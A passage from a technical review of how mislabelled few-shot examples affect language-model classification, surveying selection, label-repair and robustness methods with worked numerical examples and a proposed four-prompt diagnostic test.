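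Their method, Local Perplexity Ranking, therefore compares each example only with similar ones. It has four steps:

1. Choose the candidate examples with any method, such as TopK.
2. For each candidate, find its four nearest neighbours in the pool.
3. Compute the perplexity of these five pairs, and rank them from lowest to highest.
4. If the candidate's rank divided by 5 is at least 0.5, replace it with its nearest neighbour whose own value is below 0.5.

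Suppose TopK picks the organ question with the answer "Earth", and the five pairs have these invented perplexities.

| Pair | Answer | Perplexity | Rank ÷ 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | wrong | 30 | 0.8 | replace |
| Nearest neighbour | wrong | 34 | 1.0 | reject |
| Second nearest | right | 19 | 0.2 | use instead |
| Third nearest | right | 21 | 0.4 | acceptable |
| Fourth nearest | right | 24 | 0.6 | reject |

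The second nearest neighbour takes the candidate's place. The method also rejects the fourth, although its answer is right. Three of the five pairs always fail the test, so the method replaces many good examples with slightly less similar ones. With a fully correct pool, this lowered TopK's average over the six datasets only from 42.6 to 42.2.

The method helps much more under noise. On SCIQ with 60% irrelevant answers, it raised TopK's score from 29.31 to 48.06, recovering a little under half of the loss from the clean-pool score of 68.62. At 20% noise, which is closer to the rates in audited datasets, it raised the six-dataset average from 33.8 to 40.1, recovering about 70% of the loss.

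Comparing perplexity across the whole pool works less well than comparing it locally when noise rates are low. Gao and colleagues took the lowest-perplexity examples from a set of 100, which tends to favour easy questions over relevant ones. When the examples had correct answers, this scored 40.7 on average across the selection methods, against 43.0 for the local version. At 60% irrelevant noise it scored higher, at 30.2 against 27.9. It took about five times as long as the local version.

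The local method assumes that most of the pool is correct. When Gao and colleagues raised irrelevant noise from 60% to 90%, the method's benefit for TopK fell from about 10 points to 1, because a wrong answer then has mostly wrong neighbours. The method also assumes that similar examples with correct answers have similar perplexity, which may not hold for a weak model. At 60% irrelevant noise, it added 5.2 points for the open-weight model OPT-6.7B but only 0.5 for the 1.3-billion-parameter version.

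Systematic errors break the first assumption even in a mostly correct pool, because the neighbours share the mistake.

### Selection from noisy classification pools

Gao and colleagues also tested classification on SST-2 and a set of news articles, using GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Wrong labels barely lowered accuracy when the examples were random, but lowered it substantially when the examples were chosen with TopK or DPP. Lyu and colleagues similarly found that label correctness mattered much more for near neighbours than for random examples. The curves for GPT-J suggest that a larger model would probably be less robust to wrong labels even with random examples.

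For classification, a simpler check replaced perplexity. It tests whether a candidate's label matches its neighbours' labels. Replacing the mismatched candidates significantly improved both TopK and DPP. The check is likely to work well for clearly separated classes. Near a boundary, such as the one between *card_arrival* and *card_delivery_estimate*, correctly labelled neighbours can have different labels, so the check may remove good examples of the distinction the model needs to learn. It would also miss many of the memos filed as letters in RVL-CDIP, wherever most similar documents have the same wrong label.

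*Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions* compared selection methods on four two-class tasks after flipping 20% of the pool's labels. Its method gives each example an influence score, which estimates how much a small classifier's error on validation data would fall if that example counted for more in training. Mislabelled examples tend to increase the error and so get low scores. One version of the method deletes the lowest-scoring 10% of the pool before retrieval, and another gives influence and similarity equal weight when choosing examples.

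| Method, with Llama-2-13B | SST-2 | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.2% | 74.3% |
| Cosine similarity | 82.6% | 74.1% |
| BERTScore similarity | 80.4% | 74.4% |
| BM25 | 88.0% | 74.3% |
| Deleting 10% of the pool, then similarity | 82.0–88.8% | 72.9–73.8% |
| Blending influence with similarity | 86.4–93.6% | 76.5–77.4% |

On average, similarity retrieval did no better than random selection at this noise rate. On SST-2, where the model needs examples least, both embedding-based methods did worse than random selection.

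Deleting suspect examples didn't help either. The paper suggests that deletion discards useful texts along with the wrong labels. It also removed too few examples: even if all of them had been mislabelled, 11% of the remaining labels would still be wrong. Deleting 10% at random gave nearly the same averages, so the influence scores added little to deletion. Blending worked better, perhaps because it affects every choice instead of removing a fixed share of the pool. It added about 3 points on average, though some versions lowered accuracy on individual tasks. The comparison has no zero-shot score, so it doesn't show whether any of these prompts was better than having no examples.

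*Learn to Select* reports that its re-ranking method beat the others on three tasks even when every label was reversed. That left no correctly labelled examples to find, so the method's advantage must come from choosing better-matched texts. The result therefore doesn't show that the method can avoid mislabelled examples when only some labels are wrong.

*Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) conflicts with the other results. It chose examples using estimated gradients, and its final performance was the same with true labels, model-generated labels and randomly shuffled labels. This could happen if the examples mainly help the model recognise the task. The result is harder to reconcile with the copying experiments, and suggests that the damage from wrong labels depends on whether the selection method favours near-duplicates of the query.

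## Can the wrong labels be repaired?

Switching to a zero-shot prompt removes the wrong labels but also loses any benefit from the correct ones. A repair is meant to keep that benefit while reducing the harm from the wrong labels, either by correcting labels or by making the model rely on them less. Unlike a zero-shot prompt, most repairs need something extra, such as a set of labels known to be correct, a trained classifier or access to the model's internals.

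### Correcting labels with a second model

Kang and colleagues compared five repairs on three datasets. The task in MRPC is to judge whether two sentences mean the same, in SST-5 to grade film-review sentences from "terrible" to "great", and in the third dataset to label tweets as hate speech or not. They flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels in the pool and put ten retrieved examples in each prompt. They ran the tests with two retrievers, EPR and TopK, and three open-weight models, GPT-Neo, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B.

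All five repairs use a clean set, 10% of the training data with its labels left unflipped. That comes to about 370 sentence pairs, 850 review sentences or 900 tweets. Four of the repairs use it to train a helper classifier, a small BERT model:

- Correction replaces every example's label with the classifier's prediction.
- Weighting keeps the label and writes "high" or "low" beside it, according to the classifier's confidence in it.
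- Reordering puts the examples with low-confidence labels first and those with high-confidence labels last, next to the query, where models tend to give examples more weight.
- Selection discards examples whose labels have a confidence below 0.3.

The fifth repair, rectification, is their own proposal. They trained a GPT-2 model to take all ten examples, some with deliberately flipped labels, and output a corrected label for each. The helper classifier uses only the text it is labelling, while the rectifier also uses the label given with that text and the other nine examples.

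The table shows GPT-Neo's accuracy on MRPC with the EPR retriever.

| Repair | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 76.0 | 75.5 | 67.9 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| Correction | 72.1 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Weighting | 78.2 | 77.2 | 74.8 | 70.8 | 53.4 | 58.3 |
| Reordering | 79.4 | 68.1 | 62.0 | 49.0 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rectification | 78.4 | 77.7 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 76.2 |

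Correction gives the same score at every noise rate because it ignores the given labels. It lowers the score by 6 points when those labels are right, and starts to help only when about a quarter of them are wrong. Reordering is worse than no repair as soon as the pool contains any noise, and selection also collapsed on this dataset. Kang and colleagues blame the helper classifier, which labelled 82% of the MRPC examples correctly. Reordering puts the examples with the highest classifier confidence next to the query, so the classifier's confident mistakes probably get the most weight.

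Correction failed in a different way on the tweets. With the EPR retriever, all three models scored exactly 57.3% after correction. Three different models are unlikely to get the same score unless they gave the same answers, probably "No" to every tweet. The classifier labelled 91.6% of the retrieved tweets correctly, but EPR retrieved mostly non-hateful tweets, so a classifier that answered "No" to nearly everything would score that well too.

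Rectification did much better. For Llama2-7B, it raised mean accuracy across the noise rates and ten random seeds from 63.7% to 70.2% on the tweets, from 72.0% to 77.2% on MRPC, and from 47.2% to 49.5% on SST-5. Results also varied less between seeds.

Those averages include noise rates of up to 50%, far above those in most audited datasets. At realistic rates the benefit is small. On the tweets with the TopK retriever, rectification lowered GPT-Neo's accuracy from 65.7% to 64.2% when no labels were wrong. It raised accuracy from 63.3% to 63.7% at 10% noise, and from 50.3% to 64.0% at 50% noise. Rectification starts to improve accuracy at roughly 8% noise.

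The rectifier's own accuracy explains why. Kang and colleagues measured the share of example labels that were right after rectification:

| Labels right before | MRPC | SST-5 | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.3% | 67.3% | 95.1% |
| 70% | 86.1% | 65.2% | 94.8% |
| 50% | 83.8% | 62.4% | 94.1% |

At 10% noise, the rectifier does not improve MRPC's labels, and on SST-5 it raises the share of wrong labels from 10% to 33%. Yet GPT-Neo's accuracy on SST-5 was about the same with the rectified labels as with the original 10% noise, presumably because the rectifier's mistakes are milder. It may change "great" to "good", whereas a random flip can change "great" to "terrible". Real annotators also confuse neighbouring classes, and nobody has shown that a rectifier trained on random flips can correct that kind of error.

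With the TopK retriever, which retrieved a more balanced mix of tweets, Llama2-7B fell from 71.4% with clean labels to 55.8% at 50% noise. With the EPR retriever, it fell only from 59.5% to 52.9%. This smaller drop isn't good evidence of robustness, because the model had gained little from EPR's examples even when their labels were clean.

Kang and colleagues report no zero-shot scores, so we can't tell from their results whether any repaired prompt beats a prompt with no examples. If always answering "No" scores 57.3%, Llama2-7B's unrepaired TopK prompt was already no better than that at 40% noise.

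### Finding suspect labels with confident learning

Confident learning, the technique behind the correction that took the banking prompt from 59.6% to 72.0%, doesn't need a clean set. Northcutt and colleagues used it to find errors in test sets. It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on part of the data and record its class probabilities for the rest, then rotate the parts until every item has probabilities from a classifier that never saw it. A classifier that had trained on a mislabelled item might simply have memorised its label.
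2. For each class, average that class's probability over the items labelled with it. The average becomes the class's threshold.
3. Count an item as probably belonging to a class if its probability for the class reaches the threshold. The items whose probable class differs from their label give an estimate of the number of errors.
4. Rank the items by margin, the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. Flag the estimated number of items, starting from the lowest margin.

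Here are eight bank queries with invented probabilities.

| Query | Label | P(*change_pin*) | P(*getting_spare_card*) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *change_pin* | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | *change_pin* | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | *change_pin* | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 4 | *change_pin* | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.60 |
| 5 | *getting_spare_card* | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 6 | *getting_spare_card* | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
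| 7 | *getting_spare_card* | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 8 | *getting_spare_card* | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.80 |

The threshold for *change_pin* is 0.65, the average of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.20. The threshold for *getting_spare_card* is 0.625. Query 4 is labelled *change_pin* but passes the threshold for *getting_spare_card*, and query 8 is labelled *getting_spare_card* but passes the one for *change_pin*, so both are probably mislabelled. Query 7 passes neither threshold, so the method doesn't count it. One in four *change_pin* queries looks wrong, as does one in three of the *getting_spare_card* queries that count. Scaling both rates to four queries per label gives 1 + 1.33 = 2.33 errors. The method rounds this to two and flags queries 8 and 4, which have the lowest margins.

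A flag is a reason to look at an item, and often a false alarm. On average across the ten datasets that Northcutt and colleagues audited, crowd workers confirmed 51% of the flagged items as errors. The results for text were:

| Dataset | Flagged items checked | Workers upheld the original label | Workers agreed on the suggested label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 93 | 11 | 22 |
| IMDB | 1,310 | 585 | 173 |
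| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 | 268 | 302 |

On the remaining items, the workers reached no majority, chose both labels or chose neither. Automatically replacing every flagged IMDB label would have fixed 173 clear errors but overturned 585 labels that the workers thought were right. For a few-shot prompt, deleting the flagged items is safer than relabelling them, because a prompt uses only a handful of examples and deletion would remove only 5% of the IMDB reviews.

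Confident learning also assumes that the chance of an error depends on an item's true class, not its text. That assumption fails for the systematic errors Larson and Leach describe, so the method tends to miss them.

### Replacing the labels with the model's own answers

Another repair is to discard the given labels and have the language model label the examples itself. The model produces the first set of labels from zero-shot prompts, which requires only computation.

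Gu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations*, had GPT-4o-mini label texts with no examples and output a confidence score for each label. They used the 10% with the highest confidence as examples in the final prompt. Accuracy on a BANKING77 task rose from 61.5% zero-shot to 78.0%, and on financial news from 91.0% to 94.5%. The scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests 200 test items per task. If so, the banking gain is nearly four standard errors, but the financial news gain could be chance. They also report the best result over several numbers of examples, which slightly inflates the gains.

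The confidence filter matters a great deal. In a related test that started from 16 correctly labelled examples, adding self-labelled examples without the filter did worse than using the 16 alone in 20 of 32 settings. The filter keeps only a tenth of the labels, so getting 100 examples takes 1,000 calls to the model.

Liu, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-to-Strong Generalization*, began with randomly labelled examples instead. They used these examples to label a training set, kept the most confident predictions for each class as the new examples, and repeated this for four rounds. They compared the result with ordinary prompts on 17 classification tasks, and on two tasks with 28 and 77 classes. The scores below are average macro-F1 for Llama-3-8B with 16 examples.

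| Prompt | 17 ordinary tasks | 2 tasks with many classes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 40.7 | 21.4 |
| Random labels | 43.8 | 2.5 |
| Correct labels | 61.1 | 29.1 |
| Self-made labels | 61.4 | 33.4 |

Random labels did slightly better than no examples on the ordinary tasks, but severely hurt performance on tasks with many classes, where nearly every random label is wrong. Four rounds of relabelling recovered all of that loss. Examples the model labelled itself did better than correctly labelled ones, but the comparison is uneven because the method picked texts the model was sure about, while the correctly labelled examples were drawn at random. Extra rounds didn't help, and the accuracy of the chosen examples sometimes fell between rounds.

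Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for a whole set of labels that fit together. They score a set by how well the model predicts each label from all the others:

score = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples)

Labels that contradict each other lower the score, for example when two different answers to the same sum are both labelled "true". Without this penalty, giving every item the same label would score well. The search starts with eight randomly labelled examples, then adds or changes one label at a time, usually keeping changes that raise the score. For judging mathematical solutions and common misconceptions, the resulting labels worked as well as the correct ones. For judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless, they worked better than the dataset's human labels.

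The researchers found two limits to the method. When the search started from zero-shot predictions for every item, it often got stuck in a poor solution, so confident mistakes that are consistent with one another can go uncorrected. The method also did no better than guessing on an invented task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. A model can't label examples by a rule it has no way to infer. If a bank files lost-card messages under an unusual heading, self-made labels will miss the convention the examples were meant to teach.

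### Making the model rely less on its examples

Some repairs leave the wrong labels in place and try to change how the model uses them. The simplest is to add a note to the prompt. The warning Mauck and Mueller tried on banking queries made no clear difference.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Corrective In-Context Learning*, tried a more explicit version. They first had the model classify the examples and the query. A second prompt then showed each example with the model's prediction and the correct label, followed by the query with the model's first answer, and asked for a corrected answer. They tested this on 17 datasets with four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters and eight examples per prompt. The method did worse than an ordinary few-shot prompt. The gap widened as the share of corrected mistakes among the examples grew, and it was statistically significant when that share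 was 25% or more.

Even a prompt like this, which states which label is wrong and gives the right one next to it, wasn't enough. If all eight examples show a wrong first answer, the model may infer that first answers are always wrong and change good ones too. The same paper found that ordinary prompts gained nothing from hard examples, meaning those the model had misclassified, even with correct labels.

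In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) read off a prediction at each layer from the middle of the model onward, much as the logit lens does. They take the first prediction whose confidence reaches a threshold as the answer, and fall back on the model's zero-shot answer if none does. Stopping early helps because much of the copying of wrong labels happens in the later layers.

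The method chooses the threshold by measuring the loss relative to zero-shot. A query counts +1 if the examples turn a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if they turn a wrong answer into a right one, and 0 otherwise. If the examples make 8 right answers wrong out of 100 and 6 wrong answers right, the average loss is 0.02, so the few-shot prompt is 2 points less accurate than zero-shot. The user sets a limit, such as 0.05, and a statistical test on a labelled calibration set finds a threshold that keeps the average loss within it. Earlier methods of this kind counted every −1 as 0, so they would calculate a loss of 0.08 in the same case and reject the threshold.

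The average loss stayed within the limit on all eight classification tasks and for all four Llama models tested. But the limit applies to the average over prompts, so the loss on any single prompt can exceed it. The calibration data must also resemble the real queries. In these tests, a prompt's examples were either helpful or harmful as a set. Wynn and colleagues leave prompts that mix the two to future work, although a real prompt usually has one or two wrong labels among many right ones.

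Context Tuning instead adjusts what the model stores about the examples. When a model reads a prompt, it stores numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) starts from these numbers and adjusts them by gradient descent so that the model better predicts each example's label from the other examples. The model's weights don't change. With correct labels, accuracy was as follows.

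| Task set and model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Context Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 language tasks, GPT-2 | 34.9% | 35.6% | 44.2% |
| Exam questions (MMLU), Llama-3.2-3B | 35.8% | 41.2% | 43.7% |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BBH), Llama-3-8B | 40.9% | 50.4% | 57.9% |

On the 26 language tasks, the ordinary few-shot prompt with correct labels beats zero-shot by only 0.7 points, so almost any label noise would put it below zero-shot. Context Tuning with correct labels beats zero-shot by 9.3 points. When Lu and colleagues replaced a growing share of the example answers with wrong options, Context Tuning beat both the ordinary few-shot prompt and another tuning method with up to 75% of the answers wrong. In these noise tests they compared it only with those two methods, so it could still be below zero-shot at the higher rates.

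This works even though the wrong labels become training targets, probably because the tuning hides each example while predicting its label, and nothing in the other examples predicts a random error. The tuning could learn a systematic error, because that is predictable from the other examples. The method also needs access to the model's internals and took 7 to 145 seconds of training per task.

Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, change a single number. An attention head divides its scores by a temperature τ before turning them into weights:

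weights = softmax(scores / τ)

A higher temperature τ spreads attention more evenly across the examples, so one heavily weighted wrong example does less harm. For two examples with scores 2 and 0, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12 at τ = 1, and 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 2.

They worked out the best temperature for a simplified transformer that predicts a number from d inputs. With inputs and task weights of variance 1 and l examples, it is approximately

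τ = 1 + (σ² + d) / l

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the examples' answers. Noise with a variance of 4 therefore raises the best temperature by 0.4 with 10 examples but by only 0.04 with 100, because a long prompt averages the noise out by itself.

They then tested Llama2-7B on science questions, using prompts whose examples had plausible but false answers. A suitable temperature improved its scores, and the best temperature rose with the share of false answers. A user can estimate the best temperature from the model's attention scores, without clean labels. However, the test covered question answering, not classification, and the theory treats noise as a small error in a number, which is much milder than a label from the wrong class.

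### What else a clean set could do

Kang and colleagues could have used the correctly labelled examples that trained their rectifier as the example pool. Ten examples retrieved from those 370 sentence pairs would need no repair. They would be less similar to the query than the best matches in the full pool, which matters on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Kang and colleagues don't report how this approach compares with using the rectifier. Someone who uses the same 16 examples in every prompt needs only those 16 labels to be correct, and can check them by hand in a few minutes.

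Anyone with several hundred clean labels can also train a classifier and use it directly on the queries. On MRPC, Kang and colleagues' BERT classifier labelled 81.9% of the examples correctly, while Llama2-7B with rectified examples got 77.2% of the test queries right. The classifier had trained on a tenth of the pool. If it had memorised those items and they made up a tenth of the examples it labelled, its accuracy on new pairs would be about 80%, still slightly higher than the repaired prompt's. On SST-5, the same calculation gives the classifier 44%, below Llama2-7B's 49.5%.

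The retrieved examples can classify the query without a language model, by a vote among the nearest neighbours. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* uses this vote as a benchmark for its prompts. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) omits few-shot prompts because some of its datasets have so many labels, and compares zero-shot prompts with classifiers trained on all the labelled data.

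## How can one tell whether wrong labels are to blame?

Correctly labelled examples can also lower accuracy, so a low score with mislabelled examples doesn't prove that the wrong labels caused it. The direct check is to correct the labels, keep the rest of the prompt the same and run the test again. It also helps to know about other possible faults, because several of them affect accuracy in the same way as wrong labels.

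### Correct examples that lose to zero-shot

Qiu and colleagues gave 15 instruction-tuned models 32 film-review sentences from SST-2 as examples, then repeated the test after editing some sentences to reverse their sentiment. They updated the labels to match, so every example stayed correct. For instance, adding "I can't say" to the start of a positive sentence about a wonderful film made it negative. Each score is an average over 100 random choices of which examples to edit.

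With unedited examples, the models did about as well as zero-shot or better. With all 32 examples edited, 12 of the 15 models scored below zero-shot, seven by 5 to 40 points. Llama-2-7B dropped from 96.4% zero-shot to 56.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 98.2% to 66.0%. The other five of the 12 lost less than a point, which could be due to a single test sentence, since the scores suggest a test set of about 110. Llama-3.1-70B stayed at 100%. The harm also took many edits, as Llama-2-7B still scored 98.5% with a quarter of the examples edited.

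Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models treated the reversal as part of the rule. In the edited examples, words such as "wonderful" appear next to the label "negative", much as they would if someone had flipped the labels of ordinary reviews.

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* found a large drop without any editing. It tested five models on 200 articles from AG News, a collection of news stories in four classes. The scores are macro-F1, in percent.

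| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

Llama 3.3 70B had the best zero-shot score of the five and lost 27 points with two examples. Its 95% interval was 86.4 to 94.5 without examples and 57.4 to 69.4 with two, so chance variation among the 200 articles can't explain the drop. But those intervals don't account for the choice of examples. The study used one fixed selection, always in class order, so it measured the drop only for that selection and order.

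The same model lost little accuracy on another news task. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) tested it on 204 Ukrainian news texts in seven categories. It scored 58.3% without examples and 55.9% with them, a difference of five texts, which is well within what chance could produce. The nine other models that gave usable answers all gained between 2.5 and 47.5 points from the examples. This doesn't refute the AG News result, because the language and prompts differed and the low zero-shot score left less room for a drop. Ovcharov also used a copy of the model with its weights compressed to 4 bits, which may change how it responds to examples.

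To separate the effect of a few-shot prompt's extra length from that of its content, Ovcharov replaced the examples with random text of the same length. The experiment measured how far the model's internal state, just before it answers, moved from its zero-shot position. In Llama 3.3 70B, random text moved it 79% as far as real examples did. This control doesn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show how many more answers the model gets wrong because of the extra length.

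Qiu and colleagues did measure accuracy in a similar control, replacing all 32 review sentences with neutral facts, such as one about the sun rising. Llama-3.1-8B scored 95.1% and Llama-2-7B 85.6%, both far better than with the edited reviews, so length explains only a small part of that loss.

Ovcharov also stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to the examples. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose to 59.3%, which Ovcharov takes as causal confirmation that the examples were harming it. The evidence is weak because the net gain over the ordinary few-shot prompt was seven texts out of 204, which would not be statistically significant if two or more texts had changed from right to wrong. The test also didn't fully remove the examples' influence, since the words of the query could still attend to them and pass information on to the last token.

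*Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports larger losses from a test of seven models on the outcomes of 273 court decisions. Adding three examples lowered Qwen3 235B's score from 93.8% to 67.8%, Nemotron Super 3's from 96.0% to 83.2% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 89.7% to 81.0%. Three of the other models gained slightly. Ovcharov attributes the losses to Ukrainian's rich word endings, but didn't try the same examples in translation. Mislabelled examples are another possible cause, since the rules that first labelled the decisions made errors and Ovcharov didn't test corrected examples. The results also vary a great deal between runs. With the original instructions, Qwen3 scored 67.8% few-shot in the main comparison and 49.1% in a later test of prompt wording.

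Good examples can also lower the accuracy of reasoning models. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave models detailed worked solutions to problems closely resembling each test question. On competition mathematics, one solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. The models sometimes treated the test question as if it were the example problem and copied the example's steps. Classification needs much less reasoning, so the effect may be smaller there.

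### Missing classes and unlucky orders

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, traced much of GPT-3's instability to a bias towards certain answers regardless of the input. The model favoured labels that appeared often or late in the prompt, and words common in ordinary text. With three positive reviews followed by one negative, the 2.7-billion-parameter version answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time. Reordering the same four examples could raise its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

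These preferences explain how one correct example can be worse than none. The model often repeats the only label it has seen. On DBPedia, a 14-class topic task, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

The mix and order of labels in the prompt may also explain part of the AG News result. With four classes, a prompt of one, two or three examples must leave out at least one class, and Llama 3.3 70B did worst in that range. With eight examples in class order, the last two share a label. The paper instead suggests that a few examples push the model into unhelpful deliberation, but it tests neither explanation. Liu found a much larger collapse when all eight examples had the same label, though mainly in small base models.

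Balancing the examples doesn't always fix the problem. On the Ukrainian court decisions, Ovcharov first gave one example of each rare outcome, although 84% of the decisions had the outcome "granted". Switching to four "granted" examples and one "denied" didn't help. Qwen3 235B scored 67.4%, about the same as before, and Nemotron Super 3 fell further, to 80.2%.

Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, measured the bias towards particular classes directly. Their tasks ask whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the mix of labels a model predicts with the true mix, using

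distance = ½ × Σ |share of predictions in a class − true share of that class|

A model that gives the same answer to everything scores 0.67 on a balanced three-class task such as MNLI. On that dataset, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.26 without examples and 0.61 after a single correct example labelled "neutral". Phi-4-mini gave one class for everything with up to five examples, even though the set-ups included one example of each class. With 15 examples it was among the best models.

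Newer models usually vary less than GPT-3 did. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew ten sets of examples for each task, put each set in ten orders and scored every prompt on 500 test items. Across tasks and models, the standard deviation was 2.3 points between sets and 2.0 points between orders of the same set. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. A swing of 4 points can therefore come from the draw of examples alone.

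Which order of examples works worse depends on the model. When Qiu and colleagues edited 24 of their 32 examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.4% with the edited ones first and 97.1% with them last. Llama-2-7B did slightly better with them first.

A simple check is to give the prompt an input with no content. With one two-example prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 rated the text "N/A" 61.8% positive, where an unbiased model would give 50%. They correct for this by dividing each label's probability by its probability for the empty input. A review that the model rates 60% positive then scores 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer becomes negative. If this correction recovers most of the accuracy that a few-shot prompt lost, the examples were mainly biasing the model towards one class. Wrong labels can also cause this bias by changing the mix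 of labels in the prompt, so the check narrows the possible causes but doesn't rule out wrong labels.

### Answers that the parser can't read

A parser that searches a model's written answer for a class name can mark a correct answer as wrong. Examples change how models phrase their answers, so the parser can fail at different rates on zero-shot and few-shot answers. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, the original parser failed on 19.5% of Llama 3.3 70B's zero-shot answers and 76% of its five-shot answers. The measured five-shot macro-F1 was 25.6% with that parser and 78.5% with a new one.

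The published code doesn't account for these failures. The original parser looks for a class name anywhere in the answer, so it would find "World" in the sentence that the paper gives as a typical failure. The new parser, as printed, can recover only variants of "Science/Technology", and those can't make up three-quarters of the answers. The sample sentence also has 20 words plus punctuation, so the study's limit of 20 tokens would have cut it off before the label. Something else probably changed between the two sets of scores, and the drop to 63.5% needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

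Parsing can also make few-shot prompts look better than they are. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 52.5% to 86.5% with one example, which the paper attributes to the model learning the answer format. The gain would be much smaller for someone who had already fixed the format another way.

Dikaios and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the probability of each allowed label, so every query gets a valid answer. If a service doesn't provide probabilities, it helps to count the unreadable answers for each prompt and read a few dozen of them.

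### Examples that don't resemble the queries

Correctly labelled examples can also come from a different kind of text than the test inputs. Qiu and colleagues tested their prompts on both ordinary and edited review sentences, and their results show how much performance depends on whether the examples match the inputs.

| Model | Test sentences | Zero-shot | 32 ordinary examples | 32 edited examples |
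|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | ordinary | 96.4% | 100.0% | 56.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | edited | 93.6% | 48.0% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ordinary | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | edited | 79.1% | 37.3% | 99.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | ordinary | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | edited | 97.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

On the edited sentences, ordinary examples with correct labels lowered Llama-2-7B's score from 93.6% zero-shot to 48.0%, and Qwen2.5-32B's from 79.1% to 37.3%. With edited examples, which matched the test sentences, Llama-2-7B recovered most of the loss and Qwen2.5-32B scored well above its zero-shot result. Gemma-4-31B did well with either kind. Matching doesn't always help, since Gemma-4-2B scored lower with edited examples (28.8%) than with ordinary ones (46.1%).

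Something similar could happen when a company draws its examples from last year's emails and uses the prompt on this year's chat messages. Those examples may also have wrong labels, but correcting them would not fix the mismatch between the emails and the chat messages.

### A test that isolates the labels

Four prompts are enough to separate wrong labels from these other causes:

- the zero-shot prompt
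- the few-shot prompt with the labels as they are in the pool
- the same examples in the same order, with corrected labels
- the same examples in the same order, with no labels

All four should have the same instruction and list of classes, and the same scoring method. Suppose they give these results on 500 queries.

| Prompt | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 440 | 88% |
| Labels as given | 420 | 84% |
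| Labels corrected | 450 | 90% |
| Labels removed | 435 | 87% |

The clean gain is 2 points and the noise loss is 6, so wrong labels account for the whole 4-point deficit. If the corrected prompt had scored 85% instead, the clean gain would be −3 points and the noise loss only 1. Correcting the labels would then recover a quarter of the deficit, and the zero-shot prompt would still be better.

The prompt without labels helps to explain a negative clean gain. If it also scores below zero-shot, the texts are doing harm, perhaps because they are long or unlike the queries. If it matches zero-shot, the corrected prompt's labels are lowering the score even though they are right, and the likely causes are class balance and order. The unlabelled texts can go under a heading such as "Other messages from customers". Leaving a blank after "Intent:" could lead the model to leave its own answer blank.

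People should do the relabelling, because automatic correction leaves some errors in place. There should preferably be two of them, and they should not see the original labels. Only the labels should change, because redrawing the examples as well complicated the banking experiment. When a system retrieves different examples for each query, the relabelling has to cover every example retrieved for the test queries.

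### How many draws and how many queries

If the prompt in use will be fixed, the test should use that prompt. If its examples will change, the test should average results over several sets of examples, and ten is a reasonable number. Given the variation that Li and colleagues found between sets, using ten sets instead of one reduces the standard error due to the choice of examples from 2.3 points to about 0.7.

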